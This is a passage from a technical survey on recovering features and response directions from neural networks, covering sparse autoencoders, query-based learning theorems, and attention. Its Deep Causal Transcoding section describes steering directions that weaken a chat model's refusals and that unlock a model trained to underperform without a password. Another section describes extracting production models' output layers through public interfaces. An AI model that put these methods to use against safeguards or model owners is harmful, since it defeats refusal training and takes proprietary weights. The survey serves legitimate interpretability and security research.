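- When a feature is present, its average weight is not too small.
- For any two features, the second is present in much less than 1/√n of the activations that contain the first.
- The feature directions are nearly perpendicular to one another.

For each feature, the proof then constructs a weighted combination of the recorded activations in which the other features almost cancel, so the result is close to that feature's direction. One ambiguity remains, because another description may split a feature into several directions that combine to give the original.

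The condition on co-occurrence is the hardest to satisfy. With n features, each one must be present in less than 1/√n of the activations that contain any other. That limit is 1% for 10,000 features and 0.1% for a million. Real text surely exceeds it, as "December" and "Christmas" probably do in the Wikipedia passages that Prieto and colleagues used. The limit also seems to apply in practice, at least for the training method that Chen and colleagues propose. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the limit is about 6%, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

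Identifiability alone doesn't provide a practical method, so Chen and colleagues also analyze a simplified way of training a sparse autoencoder. They assume that the entries of the feature directions are independent Gaussian random numbers, that the features occur about equally often, and that each is sometimes strong. After a fixed number of training steps, with high probability, every feature has at least one neuron in the autoencoder whose weights point almost exactly along the feature's direction.

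The proof requires an extremely wide autoencoder. If each activation contains s equally strong features and each neuron is active on a fraction p of the data, it needs roughly n·(1/p)ˢ neurons. With n = 384, p = 0.01 and s = 3, this is about 380 million. Chen and colleagues used only 1,024 neurons in experiments of this size. They attribute the gap to a simplification in the theory, which treats the neurons as learning independently. In practice, once one neuron has learned a feature, the others tend to learn something else.

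The theorem guarantees that some neuron matches each true feature, but it doesn't exclude neurons that match no feature. If 380 million neurons include good matches for 384 features, a researcher who doesn't already know the features still has to work out which neurons match. Liu's corollary is stronger in this respect, because every direction on its list is close to a true response direction.

### Correct directions with incorrect values

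Even an autoencoder with the correct feature directions can give the wrong feature values. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an autoencoder with no bias and the same weights for encoding and decoding. In one example, three features have values 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two share a dimension in opposite directions, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder with the true directions gives the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first.

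The autoencoder still rebuilds the activation perfectly, because the activation contained only 0.2 along the shared dimension. Its training error on this example is zero, so more training would not improve the feature values it recovers. The same problem arose with features 0 and 2 in the pentagon, because the training objective concerns the activation, and many sets of feature values are compatible with the same activation.

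Cui and colleagues prove that an autoencoder of this kind recovers both the directions and the values in the limit where features are almost never active together. The solution is unique if the autoencoder has exactly as many neurons as there are features. The proof is about the minimum of the training error and doesn't show that training will reach it.

They also assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, which excludes the pentagon. Without a bias, activating feature 0 alone at value 1 would give each of its two neighbors a false value of 0.309, however rarely features occurred together. The reconstructed activation would be 19% too long, so shrinking the weights slightly would reduce the error. The true weights are therefore not optimal for a pentagon of unit-length directions, although another theorem in the paper claims that they are optimal for polygons in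 general.

The same assumption limits how many features the theorem can cover, because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have inner products that are all zero or negative. Under this limit, a thousand-dimensional activation could store at most 2,000 features, but much of the interest in superposition is that it might allow vastly more. Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment has 200 features in 20 dimensions, above the limit of 40, so some of the inner products must be positive. They found that individual neurons in the autoencoder became more specific as the features became sparser. This result supports their general conclusion about sparsity, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

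One suggestion for less sparse features is to give some dimensions more weight in the training error. On the language model Pythia-160M, this raised the learned features' interpretability score, which measures how well another language model can describe them, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Nobody knows whether the more interpretable directions were closer to the ones the network uses.

The table sets these guarantees beside Liu's.

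| Result | Observations | Sparsity needed | Directions allowed | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Outputs at chosen points | None | Any number, separated by γ | Nonlinear response directions up to sign, with no false ones |
| Chen and colleagues, identifiability | Recorded activations | A fixed number active, with rare co-occurrence | More than d, nearly perpendicular | Feature directions, up to splitting |
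| Chen and colleagues, training | Recorded activations | The same, with features about equally common | More than d, drawn at random | At least one neuron near each feature direction |
| Cui and colleagues | The distribution of activations | Features almost never active together | At most 2d, with no positive inner products | Feature directions and values, if training reaches the minimum |

Neither querying the network nor analyzing recorded activations can replace the other. Suppose two features always occur together with equal strength. Recorded activations then contain only the sum of their directions, so no method that relies on those activations can separate them. Queries can find both directions if a later layer responds nonlinearly to each one separately, because queries can include activations that never occur in the data.

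Suppose a network stores a feature that no later computation uses. Its direction may be easy to learn from recorded activations, but the feature has no effect on the output, so no number of queries will find it. A feature with a purely linear effect is almost as hard to find, because queries cannot separate linear responses from one another.

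## Where the queries can be placed in a real model

Liu's guarantee applies to a function that is close to a sum of ridge functions "in some known representation space". The choice of space matters because queries at two different places in the same network can return different directions, and both sets can be correct. Access also limits the choice, since members of the public can send a language model only text, while someone with the weights can set the activation at any layer.

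### One network, three query spaces

In the pentagon version of the toy model, the decoder's estimate of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·h − 0.309), and queries at the activation h return the five directions w₀, …, w₄. Now suppose a researcher can choose only the network's input x, the list of five feature values. Since h = Wx, the same estimate is

ReLU((Wᵀwᵢ)·x − 0.309).

This is a ridge function of x. Its response direction is column i of the matrix WᵀW, scaled to length one. The entries of the column are the inner products of wᵢ with the five feature directions, so for feature 0 it is

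(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

All of Liu's assumptions still hold, so the algorithm would return these five directions. But in the input space, feature 0 is the first coordinate axis, and the direction returned for it is about 51 degrees away. Features 1 and 4 raise the decoder's estimate of feature 0, while features 2 and 3 lower it, so the returned direction mixes all five features. A researcher could mistake this interference for a feature.

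Five directions in five dimensions are not overcomplete, but these five all lie in one plane, because W has only two rows, and they form a regular pentagon there. For functions with fewer directions than dimensions, Liu suggests first finding the subspace the directions span and then working inside it. Doing this here would leave five directions in two dimensions, which is overcomplete again.

A third place to query is just before the ReLUs, where the decoder has computed the five numbers wᵢ·h. If the researcher could set these numbers independently, the response directions would be the five coordinate axes, which are all perpendicular. The network has five nonlinear responses wherever the queries go in, but the number of dimensions and the angles between the response directions change with the location.

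Input queries can reveal that five responses pass through a two-dimensional bottleneck, but in general they can't determine the angles between the feature directions inside it. The regular pentagon makes input queries look more informative than they are because it happens to keep the angles the same. Suppose we replace W with AW, where A is any invertible 2 × 2 matrix, and change the decoder to undo A. The activations change, but every output stays the same. If A stretches one axis of the plane tenfold, for example, all five feature directions can end up within about 17 degrees of a single line.

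### Text as a query space

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a fixed vector for each one. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 for LLaMA and about 100,000 for GPT-4. So at each position in the text, a user can choose from only perhaps 100,000 points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

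The query algorithms described so far all need more freedom than token inputs allow, because they query points along a line, very close together or very far from the origin. A longer text offers more combinations, but each position still holds one of the same vectors. Carlini and colleagues list token inputs among the reasons earlier extraction methods do not scale to production language models, along with attention, normalization, model size and the limited precision of the outputs.

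Liu's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a language model queried through its public interface, even if the model computes a sum of ridge functions at some internal layer.

### Setting a hidden layer's activation

Someone who runs the model on their own computer can stop it at a chosen layer, replace the activation there with any vector, and run the remaining layers. They are then querying the function that those remaining layers compute.

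To define this function, the researcher must choose a layer, the token positions to change, a prompt and an output. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has a separate activation for every token position. The prompt determines the activations at the unchanged positions, and later layers combine these with the changed ones. A different prompt therefore gives a different function, which may have different response directions. The researcher has to choose an output because Liu's f returns one number, while a language model returns a *logit*, or unnormalized score, for every token in its vocabulary. A direction that has no effect on one token's logit may have a large effect on another's.

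A researcher with this much access can also do more than query the model. Standard software can compute the derivatives of the later layers directly, without estimating them from differences between outputs.

### Fitting a shallow sum to ten layers

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Deep Causal Transcoding*, use these derivatives to look for response directions inside language models. They add a vector to the activations at one layer and measure the resulting change at a later layer, averaged over token positions and over a set of prompts. In most of their experiments, the two layers are 10 and 20. With Δ for the average change, R for the size of the added vector and θ for its direction, their model is

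Δ(Rθ) ≈ f₁(v₁·θ)u₁ + f₂(v₂·θ)u₂ + … + fₘ(vₘ·θ)uₘ.

Each term is a ridge function multiplied by a fixed output vector, so each coordinate of Δ is approximately a sum of ridge functions in Liu's sense. All the coordinates share the directions v₁, …, vₘ. The origin of this query space is the unmodified prompt.

Mack and Turner argue that a formula for one hidden layer can describe ten layers of a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running total. If one layer adds "this request is harmful" and this causes a later layer to add "refuse", the pair contributes roughly one term to the sum. They also point out that the effects of random perturbations tend to fade from layer to layer, so an effect that is still visible ten layers later is probably important. An error term covers whatever the sum misses.

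Random vectors would rarely point close to any of these directions, so Mack and Turner instead try to match the derivatives of Δ at zero. They compare the response functions z, z² and exp(z) − 1.

With linear responses, only the first derivatives matter. These form a matrix, which singular value decomposition splits into input and output directions. But the matrix has many other decompositions, so this method recovers the true directions only if they are perpendicular to one another, which limits their number to d.

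With quadratic responses, the second derivatives matter. The sum of squares x₁² + x₂² from earlier doesn't determine its directions, but here each output is a vector, which can remove the ambiguity. Suppose x₁² moves the later layer along u₁, while x₂² moves it along a different direction u₂. The coefficient of u₁ in the output is then x₁², which varies only along the first axis, so the diagonals are no longer a valid alternative. Mack and Turner cite an algorithm that can recover roughly d^1.5 random directions from second derivatives. For d = 4096 this is about 260,000 directions, but the running time grows like d^6.05, which is about 7 × 10²¹ steps, ignoring constant factors. They use a faster method, but its proof only covers far fewer than d directions.

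The exponential version uses derivatives of every order. Mack and Turner prove that, if R is small enough for the Taylor series of Δ to converge, matching all the derivatives is equivalent to looking for input directions that have large effects on the later layer, with a penalty for choosing similar pairs. Their algorithm starts with a rough linear fit and then repeats three steps:

1. Make the current input directions perpendicular to one another.
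2. Compute how the total effect on the later layer changes with each input and output direction, and replace each direction with its gradient.
3. Rescale every direction to length one.

The method usually settles after about ten rounds. On a model with 7 billion parameters and a single prompt, it finds 512 directions in about 30 seconds on one GPU. There is no proof that these are the true directions.

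The final directions can overlap, because each round ends with the gradients. But the first step can't produce more than d perpendicular directions, and 512 directions in 4,096 dimensions are far from overcomplete. Mack and Turner argue that a small set of prompts probably involves fewer than d important features. That seems reasonable, but their experiments therefore don't test whether anyone can recover more directions than dimensions from a language model.

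The method also stays close to activations that the model normally produces. To choose R, Mack and Turner increase the size of random perturbations until the effect differs from the linear prediction by a set amount. In Liu's proof, by contrast, queries lie thousands of radii from the origin. Staying close is much more practical, but very different sets of directions can look almost identical near the origin, as in the ten-cosine example.

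### What the fitted directions do

Nobody has a list of the true directions, so Mack and Turner test the fitted ones by adding them to the activations and watching what the model does. In the main test, they fitted directions to 2 to 16 requests that a chat model would normally refuse. They chose the direction that weakened refusal most on 32 validation requests and measured its effect on 100 others. The exponential version did best at every sample size, followed by the quadratic version, then the linear versions.

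Mack and Turner take this as evidence that the model's real directions are not perpendicular. They may be right, but the exponential method also searches directly for large effects at the same perturbation size R as the test, so it might score better even if its directions were no closer to the true ones. A rough linear fit, based on 32 random combinations of the later layer's coordinates, also scored better than the exact linear fit, so the score depends on more than how accurately a method fits the derivatives.

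A second test used a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model answered 65% of questions correctly with the password and 3% without it. Adding the best of the 512 directions raised accuracy without the password to 23%. Some directions also have easily described effects. For example, one made a 32-billion-parameter model treat unrelated requests as questions about music theory.

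Mack and Turner see an advantage here over sparse autoencoders, whose training objective does not reward learning a feature that never occurs in the training data.

The most important finding for identifiability is that many directions had the same effect. In one experiment, 240 of the 512 directions weakened refusal by more than a chosen threshold. The average absolute inner product between two of them was 0.36, compared with about 0.012 for random directions in that space. Yet they did not all lie in a space of a few dimensions. If all 240 were noisy copies of one true direction, averaging them should produce a better one. The average did work better than a typical direction in the group, but not better than the best one.

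When Mack and Turner removed directions from the model instead of adding them, the average did have a larger effect than any single direction. They suggest that the model normally relies on one primary direction, and that many secondary directions can produce the same behavior when added artificially. They say the question is still open, and propose replacing groups of similar directions with their averages to see whether the fit to the second derivatives gets worse.

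If they are right, a complete and correct list of response directions could contain hundreds of entries for what a person would call one concept, and most of those directions might play no part in the model's normal operation. A researcher would still need recorded activations to tell which ones do.

### Recovering the last layer from outside

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final activation by a matrix with one row per token. The vocabulary is much larger than the activation's dimension d, so all the logit vectors lie in a d-dimensional subspace. Carlini and colleagues recover d without access to the model's internals by collecting logit vectors for many prompts and counting how many are linearly independent.

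The count was 2,047 on the open model Pythia-1.4B, whose true dimension is 2,048. It was 757 on GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, but Carlini and colleagues found that this model effectively uses only 757 of them. For less than $20, they also recovered the dimensions and output matrices of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make this harder.

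The recovered matrix equals the true one multiplied by an unknown invertible matrix. This is the same ambiguity as in the toy model, and it leaves the angles between the tokens' directions unknown. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to remove most of it. The model's final normalization step places its activations on a sphere, so the logit vectors lie on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown, and these preserve angles.

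This makes the result slightly interpretable. Each row of the matrix belongs to a known token, and the angles between rows show which tokens the model treats similarly at its output. With 100,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, the rows' directions are heavily overcomplete. They are also linear responses, so Liu's corollary would not require an algorithm to return any of them from a single summed output. Carlini and colleagues can separate them because the model outputs a separate logit for each token.

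The recovered matrix also lets a user compute the final activation for any prompt, up to the same linear change of coordinates. In principle, the user could then search these activations for features with a sparse autoencoder. The change of coordinates would alter the feature directions but not how strongly each feature is active. But the user can observe these activations only by choosing prompts, and can't set them directly.

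*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* also covers one layer deeper. Activations that have passed through a narrow nonlinear stage can span many dimensions while varying in only a few independent ways, just as a curve can wind through three dimensions even though a single number specifies a position on it. Measuring the number of independent ways the activations vary reveals the width of the narrow stage. Like Carlini and colleagues' first result, this gives the size of a space but not the meaning of its directions.

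### Low logit rank

Two months before the superposition theorem, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) published *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, which gives a way to study language models using only text queries. They build a large table of logits. Each row is a *history*, such as a prompt, and each column pairs a *future*, some text that might follow, with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit after the model has read the history and then the future.

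If this table has rank d, d numbers are enough to summarize any history, and the logits after every possible future are linear functions of those numbers. The output layer alone doesn't imply this, because it limits only the logits for the next token.

Golowich and colleagues measured parts of the table with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures and computed the singular values, which show how much each further dimension contributes to the best approximation. For the model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value fell roughly like i^−0.536. When singular values fall like i^−α, a fixed rank can achieve any given relative accuracy however large the table becomes if α is greater than ½, because the sum of their squares is then finite. Otherwise, the required rank grows with the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b had an exponent of only 0.374, so the structure seems to come from training.

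The trained model is just above the threshold. If the power law continued indefinitely, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation would shrink as r^−0.036, and halving the error would require multiplying the rank by about 200 million. This measure weights errors on all logits equally. Golowich and colleagues also measured the error in the predicted next-token probabilities and found that it too falls as a power of the rank.

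*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an algorithm can learn any model with approximately low logit rank by querying its logits on chosen texts, using polynomial time and polynomially many queries. Unlike Liu's theorem on ridge functions, this result uses inputs that a real language model accepts. Queries seem to be necessary, because even models of rank 2 can encode problems that most researchers believe are intractable to learn from random samples.

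However, the theorem requires the approximation error to fall like a sufficiently large power of 1/d, where d is the rank. On OLMo2-1b, the average error fell only like d^−0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on a very small model trained on children's stories. With rank 4,000, the algorithm learned to write mostly grammatical sentences, though at least one, about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper", did not make sense.

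The d numbers that summarize a history might be a new space in which to look for features. In the first of the two papers, histories with similar rows usually had related meanings. Linear relationships between histories largely held when random token sequences replaced the futures, and they overlapped between models. Golowich and colleagues used these relationships to continue a prompt by combining a model's outputs on unrelated prompts.

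They leave open how to extract concepts from this space. The coordinates are again known only up to an invertible matrix, so no single axis has a special meaning. Any meaningful directions found there would describe the model's behavior on text rather than how its layers store features, because two networks with the same logits could store features differently.

### Attention heads from vector queries

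Other results again allow arbitrary vectors as inputs, and recover parts of a transformer exactly. An *attention head* takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, x_N and gives each a weight that depends on how well it matches the last vector, q. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a head that outputs a single number. The weight on xᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢ·Mq), where M is an unknown matrix, and the output is the weighted average of the numbers xᵢ·a, where a is an unknown vector.

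A sequence of length one has all its weight on one vector, so the output is x·a, and d such queries determine a. To find M, the algorithm submits the two vectors q + u and q. Their scores differ by u·Mq, and the output is

q·a + σ(u·Mq)(u·a),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Everything here is known except u·Mq. For example, if q·a = 1, u·a = 2 and the output is 2.5, then σ(u·Mq) = 0.75 and u·Mq is about 1.1. Each query gives one linear equation for the entries of M, so d² well-chosen queries determine the whole matrix. For d = 4096, this is about 17 million queries.

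The method also tolerates small errors. Suppose d = 4096, M has Frobenius norm at most 10, and a has length at most 1, with every nonzero entry at least 0.01 in absolute value. If M is to be recovered with a total error of 0.1, the proof allows output errors of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. This is demanding but within reach of double-precision arithmetic, unlike the precision in Liu's proof.

Real transformers have many heads in each layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that the parameters are then no longer unique, because if two heads have the same M, the output depends only on the sum of their vectors a. Such heads can be merged into one, and discarded if their vectors sum to zero. Kim and Kim (2026) prove in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* that the outputs then determine M and a for every remaining head, up to the order of the heads. Ridge functions that share a direction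 merge in a similar way.

To separate the heads, Kim and Kim submit one copy of q + u followed by m copies of q. If head h has matrix M_h, it gives the first vector a weight of

r_h/(m + r_h), where r_h = exp(u·M_h q).

As m increases, this weight falls at a different rate for each head, and 2H values of m are enough to separate H heads. Further queries match the results for different choices of u and q. The full algorithm uses 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about 2.1 billion for 32 heads and d = 4096. When two heads have nearly equal matrices, their weights fall at almost the same rate, so small output errors can cause large mistakes. Kim and Kim show that no single error bound covers all models, even if the heads are distinct. Liu avoids a similar problem by assuming a minimum separation γ.

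Recovering M and a reveals which vectors attend to which others and what each contributes to the output. This helps with interpretation if the researcher already knows what the vectors represent, but it doesn't provide features for labeling them.

Both papers extend their results to a one-layer transformer in which a ReLU network follows the attention. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the output for the negated input sequence from the output for the original sequence removes the ReLUs, so both methods can recover the attention separately. Bhattamishra and colleagues then need another algorithm to learn the ReLU network. Under additional conditions, Kim and Kim can construct a transformer that computes the same function without a separate algorithm for the ReLU network, even if that network has more neurons than dimensions.

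This is closer to Liu's setting than any of the text-only results, because it handles an overcomplete set of neurons inside a small transformer. But the subtraction works only if the ReLU network has no biases and the user can reverse the sign of every input vector. A language model's vocabulary doesn't normally contain the negative of each token's vector.

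## Depth, attention, gating and normalisation

Liu's theorem applies to a deep network only if the part under study computes something close to a sum of ridge functions. In a transformer, each coordinate of a plain feedforward layer's output is exactly such a sum, but anyone with the weights can already list that layer's response directions. Queries would be more useful for a longer stretch of the network, such as everything from a middle layer to the output. That stretch also contains attention, normalization and, in many current models, gated units. None of these computes a sum of ridge functions, and neither do two plain layers in a row.

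### What a second hidden layer adds

The neuron

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1)

belongs to a second hidden layer, because its inputs are themselves ReLUs. The boundary of the region where it is active bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The creases of a ridge function run straight across the whole plane, so no finite sum of ridge functions equals this neuron exactly. A sum can still come close, but it may need a lot of terms.

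In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) proved that the number of terms needed can be exponential in the dimension. For every large enough dimension d, they construct a function g with values between −2 and 2, and a probability distribution over its inputs. A network with two hidden layers can compute g with a number of neurons proportional to d^4.75, but any sum of fewer than c·exp(cd) ridge functions has a mean squared error above a fixed constant, where c is a small positive number that the theorem doesn't specify. This holds even if the response functions are all different and are chosen by someone who knows g. The only condition is that they grow no faster than some polynomial, so the result covers every sum that Liu's assumptions allow.

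The proof, like Liu's algorithm, uses the fact that a windowed ridge function has its Fourier mass in a tube around one line. Liu credits Eldan and Shamir with this observation but uses it for the opposite purpose. A *radial* function depends only on the distance from the origin, so its Fourier mass is spread equally over all directions, and a few tubes cover very little of it. In 100 dimensions, one tube covers less than 10⁻³⁰ of a sphere centred at the origin with twice the tube's radius. A billion tubes cover less than 10⁻²¹ of that sphere, and an even smaller fraction of larger ones.

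This argument works only if g has plenty of mass far from the origin, where the tubes cover almost nothing. Eldan and Shamir therefore make g change quickly with distance. They divide space into about d² thin shells around the origin and choose a random sign for each, so g is close to 1 on some shells and close to −1 on others. A network with two hidden layers can easily approximate g. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, and the second computes g from the sum of these squares, which is the squared distance from the origin.

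The Lipschitz condition allows g, because g's slope is only polynomial in d. But Liu's running time is polynomial in the number of terms n, so if n is exponential in d, the running time is too.

It is unclear how often this happens. Some radial functions are easy to write as sums of ridge functions. The squared distance x₁² + … + x_d², for example, needs only d terms. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (2019) gives another family of radial functions on the unit ball that a network with one hidden layer can approximate to accuracy ε with about 1/ε³ neurons in any dimension. For a fixed even power of the distance, the number of neurons grows only polynomially with d. So being radial doesn't by itself make a function hard to approximate. Eldan and Shamir's theorem is about a carefully constructed example, and it doesn't show whether the later layers of a trained model are more like g or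 the squared distance.

Depth can also make Liu's algorithm slow, even when the function is a single ridge function. Eldan and Shamir describe a construction by Telgarsky that repeatedly folds an interval in half and stretches it back to its original length. Each fold needs only a few ReLUs but doubles the slope. Applying it 50 times to v·x gives a ridge function with a slope of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Liu's running time is polynomial in the Lipschitz constant, so here it would be exponential in the number of layers.

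### Approximating with more terms

The standard universal approximation result doesn't extend Liu's theorem to every network. It shows that a sum of enough ridge functions can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, but approximation by many terms doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions.

In 1,000 dimensions, we can estimate the distance of a point x from the origin by averaging |v·x| over 10,000 random directions v and multiplying by a suitable constant. At a typical point, the estimate is within about 1% of the true distance. A second random set of 10,000 directions works equally well, although each direction in it is typically about 83 degrees from the nearest direction in the first.

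This doesn't contradict Liu's theorem, because the outputs are not close enough to either sum. Adding terms doesn't help, because doubling the number of random directions reduces the approximation error by only about 30%, while the exponents in Liu's proof reduce the allowed error by a factor of at least 10²²⁶. The theorem also requires the sum to match the outputs within ε over the whole space, whereas universal approximation only covers a bounded region.

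A useful guarantee for a deep network therefore requires the network to be extremely close to a sum with a manageable number of terms, not just that some approximation exists. No experiment has shown this for consecutive layers of a trained transformer. Mack and Turner's fit to ten layers in *Deep Causal Transcoding* comes closest, but it is a local approximation with an error of unknown size.

### Gated units

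A gated unit multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input:

s(w·x)(u·x).

The function s is usually a smooth variant of the ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate that scales the second. The output depends on two projections of x unless w and u are parallel.

If s(z) = z, there is no real gate, and the unit is just a product. A product of two projections is a difference of two squares:

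(w·x)(u·x) = ¼((w + u)·x)² − ¼((w − u)·x)².

This is a sum of two ridge functions, but their responses are quadratic, so they violate the Lipschitz condition and their directions are not unique.

If the gate is a ReLU, no finite sum of ridge functions can represent the gated product exactly. For example, ReLU(x₁)x₂ has a crease along the line x₁ = 0, where its slope in the x₁ direction jumps from 0 to x₂. The size of this jump varies along the line, whereas a ridge function has the same jump all along its crease. Ridge functions in other directions can't produce the variation, because their creases meet this line only at isolated points.

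The gated unit's output also grows too fast for Liu's assumptions. Doubling x quadruples ReLU(x₁)x₂, but a sum of n ridge functions that satisfies those assumptions never exceeds nL times the length of x. So no such sum stays within a fixed distance of the gated unit everywhere, however many terms it has.

Inside a bounded region, ridge functions in many directions across the plane spanned by w and u can approximate the gated unit. A researcher who recovered these directions would have many for a single neuron, and w and u would not necessarily stand out. Liu's search would probably produce a similar set, because a gated unit's Fourier mass is spread over a plane instead of concentrated near one line. A search designed for planes might do better, but Liu's theorem doesn't cover one.

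### Attention

An attention head also multiplies terms that depend on the input. Suppose a researcher changes the activation x at one position and reads the head's output at a later position, keeping everything else fixed. One coordinate of the output is then

σ(k·x − c)(a·x) + (1 − σ(k·x − c))b,

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The first factor is the share of attention that the later position gives to x, and a·x is what x contributes. The number b is what the head would output without x, and c measures the competition from other positions. The first term is a gated unit, with σ as the gate.

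This function doesn't grow faster than x, but it isn't Lipschitz. In the simplest case, σ(x₁)x₂, moving x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the output by about 0.23x₂, which grows without limit as x₂ increases. A Lipschitz function can only change by a limited amount over a step of fixed length, so no Lipschitz function can stay within a fixed ε of this one.

The slopes can be even steeper when all the positions can vary. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention is not Lipschitz. A sequence of three numbers, 0, t and −t, shows why, taking each score to be the product of two numbers. At the first position all the scores are zero, so the head weights the three numbers equally and outputs their average, zero. If the first number increases slightly, attention shifts towards t and away from −t. The output changes at a rate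 of (1 + 2t²)/3, which grows without limit as the other two numbers move further apart. The rate is 67 when t = 10 and about 6,700 when t = 100.

Attention is Lipschitz if its inputs are bounded, but the constant depends on the bound. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds on this constant grow with both the sequence length and the size of the input vectors. This is a poor fit for Liu's algorithm, which has to query very large vectors. Kim and colleagues designed an alternative that scores pairs of vectors by the distance between them. It is Lipschitz on the whole space, provided that each head uses the same weights for both vectors when it compares them. However, it still multiplies attention weights by values, so it is not a sum of ridge functions.

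### Normalization

Transformers usually normalize a vector before passing it to an attention or feedforward layer. The most common method divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, so a vector with 4,096 entries always has length 64 afterward. This solves the problem of growth, because attention and gated units never receive very large inputs, but normalization also creates a new problem.

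If a network first normalizes its input x, multiplying x by a positive number c doesn't change the output, so f(cx) = f(x). If f is continuous at zero, letting c shrink to zero gives f(x) = f(0) for every x, so f is constant. Any non-constant f is therefore discontinuous at the origin. If its outputs in two directions differ by D, every continuous approximation, including any sum of Lipschitz ridge functions, is off by at least D/2 somewhere.

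Real normalization layers add a small constant η, typically 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, to the mean square to avoid dividing by zero. This makes the function continuous and Lipschitz, but very steep near the origin, where its slope is 1/√η, or about 316 for η = 10⁻⁵. The constant matters only very close to the origin. With d = 4096, it has a large effect on vectors of length 0.2 and almost none on vectors of length 64.

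The constant removes the discontinuity, but far from the origin scaling still barely changes the function, and this is hard to imitate with a sum of ridge functions. In any plane containing the first axis, the first coordinate of the normalized vector is close to 64cos φ far from the origin, where φ is the angle from that axis. Along a ray, a ridge function's projection v·x goes to plus or minus infinity, so a response that levels off approaches one of two values, depending on which side of the line v·x = 0 the ray lies. With n ridge functions, these lines divide the plane into at most 2n sectors, and far from the origin the sum approaches a constant in each sector. Over a full circle, the rises and falls of 64cos φ add up to 256, so in at least one sector it changes by 128/n or more, and the sum is off by at least 64/n somewhere in that sector. Averaging over many distances along each ray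 shows that the bound also holds for responses that never level off.

An approximation by a million ridge functions must therefore be off by at least 0.00006 somewhere. Liu's proof requires the error to shrink at least as fast as n⁻⁷⁵⁰. The unavoidable error shrinks much more slowly as n increases, so adding terms cannot bring even this single coordinate within the theorem's conditions.

Normalization also makes distant queries uninformative. In most current designs, each layer reads a normalized copy of the running total, which limits how much the layer can add, however large the activation becomes. On the most favorable reading of Liu's proof, queries lie about 18,000 times further out than the region of interest. If a researcher makes an activation 18,000 times its usual length, the later layers add roughly the same amounts as usual, and the final normalization shrinks their effect by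 about the same factor. The output then depends almost entirely on the direct path from the activation to the logits, and very little on the layers the researcher wanted to study. Other positions in the text receive only the normalized copy, so the extra distance makes practically no difference to them.

The researcher could instead query the network just after a normalization step by feeding arbitrary vectors to the next layer. This works for one layer, but the query bypasses the running total, and any longer stretch of the network contains another normalization step.

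### Learning deep networks from queries

A function that needs many ridge terms can still be easy to learn. For example, if we know that a function is radial, we can learn it by querying points along a single ray. So even if deep networks need many ridge terms, some other algorithm might be able to learn them from queries.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen and colleagues) proves that no efficient algorithm can learn all ReLU networks with six hidden layers, even if it can query the network on any input and receives exact outputs. The proof relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which many cryptographers accept. A similar result for some larger fixed number of layers follows from Learning with Errors, another common assumption.

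The proof hides a *pseudorandom function* inside the network, which uses a secret key to turn a string of bits into a single bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, even if it chooses the strings. Under the Diffie–Hellman assumption, a network with four hidden layers can compute such a function. Two more layers let the network accept vectors of real numbers. It treats the sign of each coordinate as a bit and outputs zero if any coordinate is too close to zero to read reliably.

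A query at any real vector therefore reveals at most one output of the pseudorandom function, which the learner could also get by querying that function on the corresponding bit string. Choosing points far away or very close together gives no advantage. An efficient algorithm that learned the network to within a mean squared error of 1/16 on Gaussian inputs would predict the pseudorandom bits better than chance, which contradicts the assumption.

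This is a second reason to doubt that deep networks are generally sums of ridge functions. If each of these networks were close enough to a sum with polynomially many well-separated, Lipschitz terms, Liu's algorithm could learn them all and break the cryptography.

Results are more positive for shallower networks. Of the algorithms described earlier, Chen, Klivans and Meka's learns every ReLU network with one hidden layer, and Daniely and Granot's learns many with two. The general question is open between that result and six hidden layers. Chen and colleagues say that settling it completely seems to require knowing how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function, which is an old open problem.

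They also describe an earlier algorithm that learns ReLU networks of any depth without biases from Gaussian samples. Its running time is polynomial in d if the number of neurons and the target error are fixed. This doesn't conflict with the hardness result, because the networks in that result have biases and grow with d.

No algorithm can efficiently learn every deep network unless these cryptographic assumptions are false. The parts of a real language model that matter for interpretability may be much easier to learn, because nobody trains a language model to hide a secret key. But a guarantee for deep models would need some further assumption about what training produces.

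### Interactions measured in language models

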